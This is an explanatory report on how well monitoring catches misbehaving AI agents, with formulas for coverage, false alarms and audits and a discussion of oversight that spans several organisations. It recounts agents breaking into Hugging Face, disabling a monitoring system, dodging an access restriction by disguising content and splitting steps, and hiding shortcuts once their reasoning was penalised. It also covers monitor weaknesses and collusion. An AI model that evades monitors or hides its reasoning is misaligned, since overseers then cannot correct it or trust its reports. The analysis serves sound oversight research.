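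Other agents may have the same fault if they use the same model, instructions or tools. The shop could search its logs for other releases that followed an incomplete test run. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards.

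Searching old records can be a big job. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised agent activity. These figures come from a small news site, so they are less certain than OpenAI's own.

### When the harm is already done

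A simple formula shows how much a fast response can help:

total harm = immediate harm + (harm per hour × hours until someone stops it)

Faster detection reduces only the harm that builds up until someone stops the agent. If an agent keeps renting servers by mistake, nearly all the harm builds up this way, and an alert after an hour saves most of the money. If the agent emails a shop's customer records to a stranger, most of the harm is immediate. The shop can revoke the agent's password within seconds, but it can't make the stranger delete the records.

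When an action can't be undone, later review can help prevent a repeat, but only a control that acts beforehand can stop it the first time. One study found that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. If that rate is typical, an agent taking 500 actions a day would need a blocking check on only about four of them.

Those four are hard to recognise in advance, as with the scratch tables. Keeping backups out of the agent's reach limits the damage from a mistake. If the shop backs up its database every hour, an agent that deletes the database destroys at most an hour of orders.

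## How much misbehaviour would monitoring catch?

Monitoring prevents harm only if four things happen. A monitor has to examine the agent's activity, it has to flag the misbehaviour, a reviewer has to confirm the flag, and someone has to act before the harm is done. The share of misbehaviour that monitoring catches in time is therefore a product:

share caught in time = coverage × detection rate × chance that review confirms the case × chance of acting before the harm

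Each factor applies only to the cases that got through the earlier steps. The chance of acting in time, for instance, refers to cases that a reviewer has already confirmed. The product can never be higher than its lowest factor, so one weak step limits the whole system:

| Set-up | Coverage | Detection rate | Confirmed | Acted on in time | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps work well | 99.9% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
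| Half the misbehaviour happens where no monitor looks | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 36% |
| Reviewers dismiss nearly half the real cases | 99.9% | 90% | 54% | 90% | 44% |
| Most responses come too late | 99.9% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8% |

In the last set-up, even a perfect detector would raise the result only from 8% to 9%. If the company acted in time in half of the confirmed cases, the result would rise to 40%.

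The later steps do fail in practice. In Yan's experiment, a model referred every unrequested action to a person, and people approved 46% of these actions. OpenAI's security tools flagged network scanning by its agents in June 2026, but the on-call staff let the test continue.

Coverage is easy to overestimate because companies measure it as a share of all activity, while the formula requires the share of misbehaviour that falls within the examined activity. Suppose a monitor examines 99.9% of 10 million sessions, leaving 10,000 unexamined. If 30 of the 100 serious cases are among those 10,000, the monitor can catch at most 70% of the cases. Misbehaviour could be concentrated in the unexamined sessions if an agent interferes with the monitor. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents disabled parts of an internal monitoring system (Rao, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*,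 2026).

### Finding 100 cases in 10 million sessions

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so false alarms far outnumber real cases even when the false-alarm rate is very low. Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions a month, and 100 of them contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor checks every session, catching 90% of the real cases and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other sessions. A second review then keeps 90% of the real cases the monitor caught and 1% of the false alarms.

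| Stage | Sessions with serious misbehaviour | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Kept after the second review | 81 | About 100 |

The company misses 19 cases, of which the monitor never flagged 10 and the second review dismissed nine.

Before the second review, fewer than one flagged session in 100 contains serious misbehaviour. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged sessions would take about 1,700 hours a month, or roughly ten people's full-time work. Those people would also have to stay alert through all the false alarms. The professional testers in Anthropic's approval experiment became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after seeing 50 or more requests, so a 90% success rate seems optimistic for tired reviewers.

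If a more careful model does the second review, people have to read only about 181 sessions, and nearly half of those contain real misbehaviour. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. If an agent's explanation misleads both models, the second will dismiss the cases that most need attention.

Suppose the company makes the monitor more sensitive, which raises the detection rate to 99% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 1%. The monitor then flags 99 real cases and about 100,000 harmless sessions, and the same second review leaves 89 real cases and 1,000 false alarms. The company catches eight more cases, but the second model has to process 90,000 more sessions, and 900 more false alarms remain after its review. That may be worthwhile if a single missed case could destroy a live database.

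The assumed detection rate of 90% is close to the better published results. Anthropic's auto mode caught between 83% and 93% of dangerous actions in three of the tests described earlier. It caught only 19% with Ji and colleagues' deliberately vague requests. At that rate, the monitor would flag 19 of the 100 cases, and the second review would keep 17 of those.

### Auditing the sessions that nobody flagged

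The company in this example knows about the 81 cases it confirmed, but it doesn't know that it missed 19. To find out, it has to examine some of the sessions that the monitor passed as harmless.

Suppose it audits a random 5% of them, the share that OpenAI reportedly uses. By the sampling formula given earlier, each month's audit has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of the 10 cases the monitor missed. If the auditor recognises 90% of the real cases they review, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 37%.

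The audit also creates a lot of work, because 5% of the unflagged sessions is about 500,000 a month. If the auditor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, as the second review does, the audit produces about 5,000 false alarms a month and, on average, less than one real case every two months. To find very rare faults, the company needs an auditor with a far lower false-alarm rate than the monitor it is checking.

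Auditors can improve their chances of finding misbehaviour by choosing which sessions to examine. Suppose 5% of the company's sessions involve credentials for a live system, and eight of the 10 missed cases are among them. Examining all of those sessions takes about as much work as the random audit but includes eight cases instead of an average of half a case. The company would still need a smaller random sample of the other sessions, because it may be wrong about which ones are risky.

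### What follows from finding nothing

If the sessions are independent and the auditor would recognise misbehaviour, an audit that finds none puts an upper limit on how common it could be, but doesn't rule it out.

Suppose a share p of all sessions contain misbehaviour, and an auditor who recognises every case examines n sessions. The chance that none of them contains any is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

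(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Any higher rate would have produced at least one finding more than 95% of the time. If the auditor recognises only a share d of real cases, each session produces a finding with probability p × d, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If the company audits 500,000 sessions with a detection rate of 90% and finds nothing, the upper limit is about 6.7 cases per million sessions. The company could therefore still be missing up to about 67 cases a month among its 10 million sessions, although in this example there are only 10.

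Multiplying the limit by n gives the number of cases that could be hidden in the examined sessions, 3 / d. That is about three cases if the detection rate is 90%, 30 if it is 10% and 300 if it is 1%. This number doesn't depend on how many sessions are examined. Examining more sessions lowers the limit on the rate of misbehaviour, but it can't make up for not knowing the detection rate.

Dividing by the detection rate d also assumes that the auditor's misses are random. Suppose an auditor catches every agent that steals a password but never catches one that weakens a test. Its detection rate for weakened tests is zero, so no number of sessions without a finding could put an upper limit on how often agents weaken tests.

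The sessions have to be independent too, meaning that what happens in one tells you nothing about the others. Agents often fail this condition. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face after communicating through a shared message board, which makes it closer to one event than to 700. Copies of a model also have the same tendencies, and employees give them similar tasks. Statisticians can adjust for this with an effective number of sessions:

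effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

m is the number of sessions in each related group, and ρ measures how alike the sessions in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 20 million sessions come in groups of 1,000 and ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 198,000 independent sessions. If monitoring would detect every case and finds none, the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour rises from one case in 6.7 million sessions to one in 66,000.

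A clean record is also much weaker evidence about what the agents will do once conditions change, for example if the company switches to a new model or gives its agents access to payments.

### OpenAI's results from March to December 2026

OpenAI published the largest set of monitoring results in this period that can be compared with these limits. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that its monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories from internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

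If "tens of millions" means 20 million trajectories, the upper limit for behaviour at the highest level would be about one in 6.7 million, assuming the trajectories were independent and the monitor recognised every such case. If the monitor could recognise only a tenth of such cases, about 30 could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently measure how much the monitor missed in open-ended real work, so its figures don't determine which scenario is closer to the truth.

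Coverage of 99.9% can still leave many trajectories unmonitored. Out of 20 million, the remaining 0.1% would be 20,000, or 20 times the number of moderate alerts. The uncovered traffic came mainly from custom-built or local set-ups, which may differ from ordinary sessions in important ways. The figure also describes only standard internal coding work, and a company can monitor nearly all of that while leaving its most dangerous activity unexamined. The agents that later broke into Hugging Face were in research runs, where OpenAI made little use of this kind of monitoring.

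By 18 November, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This closes the largest known gap in the first factor but doesn't raise the other three.

The monitor's timing limited the fourth factor. In March, it reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. If an agent took customer records one hour into an eight-hour session, the review could come seven and a half hours later. OpenAI said shorter delays would make the system more useful for security and might eventually let it check actions before the agent takes them.

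In one moderate case that the monitor caught, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and divided the work into small steps so that none would look alarming by itself. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and rewording them made such incidents less frequent but didn't end them. So an agent may try to avoid detection just to finish an ordinary task, and a detection rate measured on agents that don't try to avoid detection will overstate how often monitoring catches those that do.

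### Why employees' reports are a weak test

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that people might never have noticed. This is evidence that the monitor catches the kind of misbehaviour that people notice, but it doesn't show what share of other misbehaviour the monitor catches.

Suppose agents misbehave 100 times. In 40 cases the result is obvious, such as a deleted folder, and in 60 it is subtle, such as an unmentioned change to a test. Employees report 20 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones will catch every case employees report, but just 40% of all the misbehaviour.

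The number of reports matters too. If employees reported 30 cases and the monitor caught all of them, it could still miss up to 10% of similar cases, by the rule for zero findings.

Another source of cases could make the test harder. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from how users respond to a model, which can lead to kinds of failure that developers never thought to test for. This still depends on a person reacting to something, whereas the records of outside services can be checked even if nobody has complained. For example, the online shop could compare its deployment log with its test results to find releases that followed an incomplete test run, then count how many of them its monitor had flagged.

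### Tests with known answers

To measure a detection rate directly, a company needs cases where it already knows the agent misbehaved. OpenAI did this in March with a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI's latest monitor got a perfect score, but the company noted that the test was easier for the monitor than real work in several ways.

In October, OpenAI described a broader programme. It tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. These methods cover for one another's weaknesses to some extent:

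| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Detection of misbehaviour that really happened | Includes only incidents that somebody found |
| Simulated attacks | Detection and false alarms on cases with known answers | Real misbehaviour may look different |
| Audits of current traffic | Missed cases in normal work | Few serious cases, and auditors may miss them too |
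| Deliberate attempts to evade monitoring | Performance against a determined opponent | Shows that weaknesses exist but not how often agents use them |

The July replay of the Hugging Face runs and Anthropic's replay of its own incidents both belong in the first row. Simulated attacks give clearer results because the company knows every correct answer, but the test may be easier than the work it represents.

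Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which is one reason to compare test results with real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployments, and audits that look for bad behaviour.

Two outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in mid-2026, as they report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026).

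*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving such outsiders continuous, employee-like access and having them check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether the company properly escalates and reviews the flags. These checks correspond closely to the factors in the formula, but early assessments could not cover all of them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitors and found several unknown weaknesses. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

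### When fewer alerts are bad news

The expected number of correct alerts is the number of sessions × the share with misbehaviour × coverage × the detection rate. If alerts fall by half while the number of sessions and the coverage stay the same, the agents may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more.

In its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of undesirable behaviour. The behaviour was fairly overt, and METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

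This argument is fair, but it applies only to activity that OpenAI was monitoring, which did not include the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face weeks later.

METR's argument also makes it hard for a company to prove that its models have improved, because both many alerts and few alerts can count as signs of a problem. Planted cases help resolve this. If a monitor still catches 90% of a varied and regularly updated set of planted cases while real alerts fall by half, better behaviour becomes the more likely explanation for the fall.

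### How much the written reasoning reveals

How much misbehaviour monitoring would catch depends largely on what the agent writes in its chain of thought. A monitor can easily catch an agent that writes "the test fails, so I'll leave it out", but if the agent writes only "running the login tests", the monitor has to infer from the command that a test was left out.

The OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well monitors could use this reasoning. In some tests, the researchers changed part of a task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether the change had influenced the model. In others, the monitor had to identify how the model had reached its answer, or whether the result had a particular property, such as having been reached by cheating.

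Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that had only the actions. Monitoring worked fairly well on most leading models, but not perfectly. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not make it much harder. Asking a model follow-up questions and giving its new reasoning to the monitor also helped. The results suggest that developers could use a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power overall.

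In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a language model to score whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems.

Such scores may not carry over to small deviations. A model that writes down the many steps of a difficult mathematics problem leaves a detailed record, but omitting one failing test takes a single command and hardly any reasoning. An agent could also explain its login repair clearly and completely without mentioning that it had copied a password along the way. Emmons and colleagues say their method should complement tests with deliberately evasive models, not replace them.

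A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can miss misbehaviour even when the model isn't hiding anything, because the reasoning may leave out the most important fact. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, Mythos 5's reasoning seldom acknowledged that the internet was real, and a monitor that relied on that reasoning missed the attack.

Researchers had warned that this source of evidence could disappear. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) asks which kinds of training make reasoning less informative, and whether models will reveal less if they know someone is monitoring them. It also notes that some designs let a model reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave a monitor much less to read.

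### Google's accidental penalty

One of these dangers later arose at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A team that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the training was a success.

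A monitor that reads only the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts before the penalty and 63.6% afterwards, even if it interpreted every word correctly. A monitor that also examines actions and results might catch some of the others.

The likely explanation is that training rewards whatever lowers the penalty, and a model can lower a penalty on its reasoning by writing less about shortcuts, even if it still takes them. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. METR counts OpenAI's restraint in penalising reasoning among the company's good safety practices.

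The finding comes from one training run and concerns shortcuts, so the same percentages won't apply to data theft or sabotage. But it does show that a company can unintentionally damage its own monitor. To notice the damage, the company would need another way of detecting shortcuts, because the model would seem to have improved to anyone reading only its reasoning.

### Translating internal activity into text

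A probe only measures a pattern researchers already know about, but newer tools translate a model's internal activity into readable text. In principle, such a tool could reveal that an agent was thinking about a hidden test even if the agent never wrote that down.

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that this kind of translation was proving practical and that the tools were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic uses in production. But his team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

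That judgement fits their use as an extra check. Suppose a monitor of reasoning and actions misses 10 of 100 cases of misbehaviour, and a translation tool recognises half of any cases it sees. If the two fail independently, using both reduces the misses from 10 to 5. Used alone, the tool would miss 50. The tool would also add false alarms, because a model may think about cheating without doing it, and the translation may be wrong.

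### Using a model to watch copies of itself

OpenAI's March monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most capable model at the time, to review its coding agents. Critics objected that monitoring exists because people don't fully trust these models. If a model began to scheme, a copy of it working as a monitor might deliberately leave the scheming unreported.

A member of OpenAI's monitoring team agreed that the company had to watch for collusion but defended using its most powerful models as monitors, saying they were the best available. The team member said the main problem OpenAI saw was agents trying too hard to complete a task, or to appear to have completed it. OpenAI also checked every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

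The value of using several monitors depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose a strong model catches 90 of 100 cases. If a second copy misses the same 10, adding it doesn't help. An older model that catches only 70% of cases, but whose failures are independent of the first model's, would catch seven of those 10 and leave three. Models from one company probably miss some of the same cases, so in practice the two would together miss between three and 10. One critic pointed out that a smaller model may also be a poor choice, because developers often train small models on a larger one's output, which could pass on its faults.

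In the research described earlier, weaker monitors sometimes failed to recognise sabotage. Replacing the strongest monitor altogether to guard against collusion, which OpenAI says it hasn't seen, could therefore let through more cases of ordinary misbehaviour.

OpenAI's lack of evidence for collusion is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because OpenAI relied for much of its evidence on the monitors that might be colluding. Critics also asked how OpenAI knew that its monitor would catch an attack designed to evade it. The team member replied that an agent would first have to think of such an attack, and that current models seemed unable to control what they revealed in their reasoning, so the monitor should detect the planning. The team member also said that training models to disguise their reasoning, in order to test the monitor, was a high priority.

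That reply is reasonable for models that state their plans in their reasoning, but it makes two safeguards depend on their doing so. If training teaches a model to leave its plans out, the monitor loses its best evidence of the attack and of any collusion.

Companies can test whether a monitor favours copies of itself by planting the same misbehaviour in trajectories from the monitor's own model, an older model and another company's model, then comparing how often the monitor reports each. If it caught 90% of the cases from other models but only 70% of those from its own copies, the company would need a different monitor for those agents. Equal rates would rule out a general bias, but the monitor might still recognise the test and report its copies only then.

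## Who could see misbehaviour spread across many organisations?

A company can monitor only its own agents, and some faults are too small for any single company to notice. Suppose the online shop and 999 other firms use the same agent to prepare customers' bills. When a customer changes an order late at night, the agent adds the $12 delivery charge twice. Each firm sends 10,000 bills a month, and three have this error. Staff at the shop see three odd cases and refund the customers without investigating further, and each affected customer sees one wrong bill. Together the firms overcharge 3,000 people by a total of $36,000 a month.

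The fault would be obvious to anyone who could combine the firms' figures. Suppose each firm also makes about 20 ordinary billing mistakes a month. If those mistakes are independent, the number typically varies by about √20, or 4.5, so three more don't stand out. Across N firms there are 3N extra mistakes, and the usual variation is √(20N). The number of standard deviations above normal is therefore

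z = 3N / √(20N) ≈ 0.67 × √N

At one firm, z is 0.67. It passes 5 with 56 firms and reaches 21 with all 1,000. Even if customers notice only a tenth of all mistakes, z across the 1,000 firms is still 6.7. Real figures would give a weaker signal, because mistakes at different firms rise together in busy periods. Comparing these firms with others that use a different agent in the same month would remove much of that problem, but whoever makes the comparison needs the figures and must know which agent each firm uses.

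| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and answers from many firms, if its contracts let it keep them | Whether the bills were wrong |
| Cloud host | Traffic from its own customers, sometimes including stored prompts | Outcomes, and firms on other clouds |
| Deployer (each firm) | Its own agent's log, bills and complaints | The same fault at other firms |
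| Receiving service (a payment company) | Charges, refunds and disputes at many firms | Which agent prepared the bill |
| User (a billing clerk) | The task and the agent's summary of it | Most of the individual bills |
| Customer | One wrong bill | Whether anyone else received one |
| Regulator | Complaints and reports that reach it | Everything that nobody reports |

The payment company comes closest to seeing the pattern, but it learns little from a rise in refunds spread over 1,000 firms unless it knows what those firms have in common. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents, unlike human workers, can automatically produce detailed records of their work. In this example, however, those records are kept in 1,000 different places.

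### How developers lose their view

Many business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Safety checks can still run on each interaction, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. As an example of what such checks could miss, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

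In June 2026, Anthropic tried to regain its ability to see activity across customers by keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), an adviser to businesses described an "almost allergic reaction" to the change. Anthropic later let eligible customers use some of these models without retention while it built an alternative.

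The cloud host may see more than the model's developer does. When a customer reaches Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google may log prompts to detect abuse, and some advanced features may rule out zero retention.

Anyone can download an open-weight model. When a firm runs one on its own machines, the developer receives no data about what the model does and can't withdraw a faulty version. Forlini reports that more companies are considering running models themselves because they worry about their data, although this takes more expertise and the models may be less capable.

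OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a compromise in which software looks for patterns across interactions, but the developer's staff can't read the interactions themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem and sends the customer the full alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, and sends alerts to the customer. Anthropic's system entered public beta in November.

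These systems should help with an attack that unfolds over several sessions, but they probably wouldn't reveal the billing fault. Anthropic's system looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Pogorelec adds that it can catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by breaking into a database. A duplicate delivery charge resembles none of these. Even if the software flagged it, 1,000 firms would receive separate alerts. OpenAI could count alerts of the same type across customers, but a category such as "unintended action" wouldn't show that they all concerned delivery charges.

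### Identifiers, shared logs and common monitoring

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for a wider view. It assesses three measures: identifiers that show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one; real-time monitoring; and activity logs. More intrusive versions of each measure generally provide more information. The paper also discusses delayed and diffuse effects, which a check on one action at one firm would miss.

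Identifiers would help most with the billing fault. If every charge carried the name and version of the agent that prepared it, the payment company could compare refund rates between agents. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that identifiers also show which developer is accountable, and that governments support common identifier standards.

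By August 2026 the technical standards for identifying agents were largely ready, but the institutions to run them were not. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, points to Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent identify itself to websites, and to digital credentials that other systems can verify. No widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. Let's Encrypt made encryption certificates nearly universal among websites by issuing them free and automatically, but nobody has the standing or funding to do the same for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer may not know who relies on it.

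Identifiers are of little use if anyone can create thousands of them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. A dishonest company could use many identities to praise its own product or flood a shared database with false reports about a rival's.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can make rules for all the agents involved. An organisation that runs every agent can compare all their records. In a marketplace with common rules, the operator can require members to report incidents and send data to a shared monitor. Each member can also sign its own part of the log, so that investigators can join the parts and follow an action from one firm to the next. The signature prevents the member from later disowning the record, but it doesn't prove that the action happened. On the open internet there is no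 operator between the participants, so nobody can run a shared monitor.

The framework is mainly about agents that affect one another. In one example, a post on a public site contains instructions that agents follow and pass on. Each organisation sees only "a small local anomaly", such as an unexpected request to another service. One assessment found 506 attempts to plant such instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours. Copies of the billing agent never communicate, but a marketplace's shared monitor could also catch their fault if all the firms sold through that marketplace.

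Someone who finds a problem may still lack the power to stop it everywhere. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no equivalent exists for agents spread across many platforms. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt.

### Analysing usage without reading it

Developers can also study conversations in bulk. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. Clio uses a model to summarise conversations and remove private details, then groups similar summaries and shows staff only groups above a minimum size. It once revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules.

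Clio analyses conversations, so it shows what people ask for but little of what happened afterwards. A request to "prepare tonight's bills" looks the same whether or not the delivery charge is right. Clio also works only if the developer has the conversations, and under zero retention the developer doesn't keep them.

### Databases of incidents and near-misses

A shared incident database can use outcomes that only the firms see, and it doesn't need every firm to take part. If 1% of the 1,000 firms reported the duplicate charge, there would be ten reports of the same fault in the same product, which is enough to justify a check. The reports would need common fields for the product, its version and the type of error, or nobody could match them.

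Firms have little reason to report incidents voluntarily, because a report takes time, may embarrass them and mostly benefits others. Reid and colleagues note that organisations discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share them, and suggest that shared platforms should require members to report. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press coverage, and three wrong delivery charges wouldn't attract any.

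Pilots in the United States can report near-misses in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish whoever filed them. A similar system for agents could collect the cases that companies are least likely to publish, such as a harmful command that failed only because it timed out. Confidential reports can't reliably show how often near-misses happen, though, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Laws can require companies to report serious incidents, but a small harm such as a $12 overcharge would fall below most reporting thresholds.

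### Outside assessors inside AI companies

The companies that build agents still hold most of the evidence about them. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed placing outside assessors permanently inside these companies to test the coverage, accuracy and escalation of their monitoring.

To check coverage, assessors would send test activity through the live system and see whether a monitor examined it. They would also review the exemptions and check whether an agent could get its own activity exempted. METR's March pilot at Anthropic found both kinds of gap. The monitoring missed calls to sub-agents, and changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a program the monitor didn't cover.

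To test accuracy, they would check the company's published detection and false-alarm rates and try to fool the monitors. In the pilot, simple tricks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when METR had warned the monitor about the attack.

To test escalation, they would track how many flags were discarded by later filters and whether a reviewer saw the rest in time. The published account of METR's pilot doesn't mention a test of this stage, and Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated its own summaries and human review.

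The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting assessors. The work is expensive. The Hugging Face investigation grew from two planned days on site to six, and its AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

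The proposal mainly covers companies' own use of agents, so it would do more to prevent another Hugging Face break-in than to find a billing fault at customer firms. But Charnock and colleagues also suggest having models grade large numbers of transcripts from deployed models, and people read a smaller sample, to calculate overall rates of misbehaviour. This could reveal the duplicate charge if the grader had the firms' delivery prices and the developer had kept the transcripts.

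### Surveillance of users and workers

An agent's records can reveal a lot about the people who use it. The shop's log would show what a billing clerk asked for, which tasks she needed help with and how carefully she checked the results. An employer could collect this to catch faulty agents and then use it to rank or discipline staff. Other users discuss illnesses or legal disputes with an agent. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, because an agent can disclose private facts indirectly, for example by explaining why someone is unavailable. An outsider can also piece together facts from several messages.

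False alarms make the intrusion worse, because reviewers may read thousands of harmless sessions to find a few real cases.

Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

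However, if the 1,000 firms check their delivery charges once a quarter, short retention means many of the relevant conversations will be gone before anyone looks for them.

Firms would ease this conflict by keeping totals for longer than they keep conversations. To find the billing fault, investigators need only the number of bills each firm sent, the number it corrected and the version of its agent. None of that identifies a clerk or a customer. To investigate a break-in, however, they need to read what the agent did. A rule could then require a warrant or an independent auditor's approval before anyone opens records about an identifiable person.

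### Trade secrets and theft

Firms also worry about what they reveal to the developer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that firms give up knowledge as well as money when they use AI, because they have to disclose what they know to make it useful. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data without permission, but security specialists told Forlini that the companies may have subtler ways to learn from it. Microsoft sells AI services too, so Nadella has a commercial interest in the argument, but the worry is reasonable because a prompt can contain a firm's prices, source code or unreleased plans.

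A central store of such prompts would attract thieves, since one break-in could expose 1,000 firms. Lawyers could also demand the data. Charnock and colleagues cite a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The best argument for zero retention is that it leaves no data to steal or demand.

Storing each firm's records in its own account forces a thief to break into many accounts, though a small firm may protect its records less well than a large developer would. The monitoring software still has to read everything. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes technical limits on what that software can do. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner can't inspect, and remote attestation lets a customer verify which program is running there. Tetali lists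 appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. After an update, for example, a customer who checked the previous version of the monitor has to decide whether to trust the new one.

AI companies face a similar risk from outside assessors, who may overhear or see secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues propose requiring assessors to use company devices, restricting what they take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. Banks and nuclear plants already host inspectors under comparable rules.

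### Power for whoever holds the records

A company that could see how 1,000 firms use agents would know which products were selling and which tasks were worth automating. If it also sold AI products, it could use that knowledge to compete with its own customers, and it could cut off their access. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Many of those bans were probably justified, but at that scale one company's judgement can affect a large number of people.

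Governments could misuse the same tools. If every agent's identifier were linked to a verified person, a state could trace what its citizens read, bought and wrote through their agents. A warrant requirement would protect citizens only as long as the courts were independent.

Dividing the work between several bodies would reduce these dangers. One body could issue identifiers and another could receive only totals, while the firms keep their own records. A credential can also prove that a verified business is responsible for an agent without naming the business. An auditor could unlock the name after an incident.

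Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI does not see the records, so it may have to decide whether to restrict a customer when it knows only the type and severity of an alert. The customer can appeal, but may have to disclose the confidential material to prove its innocence.

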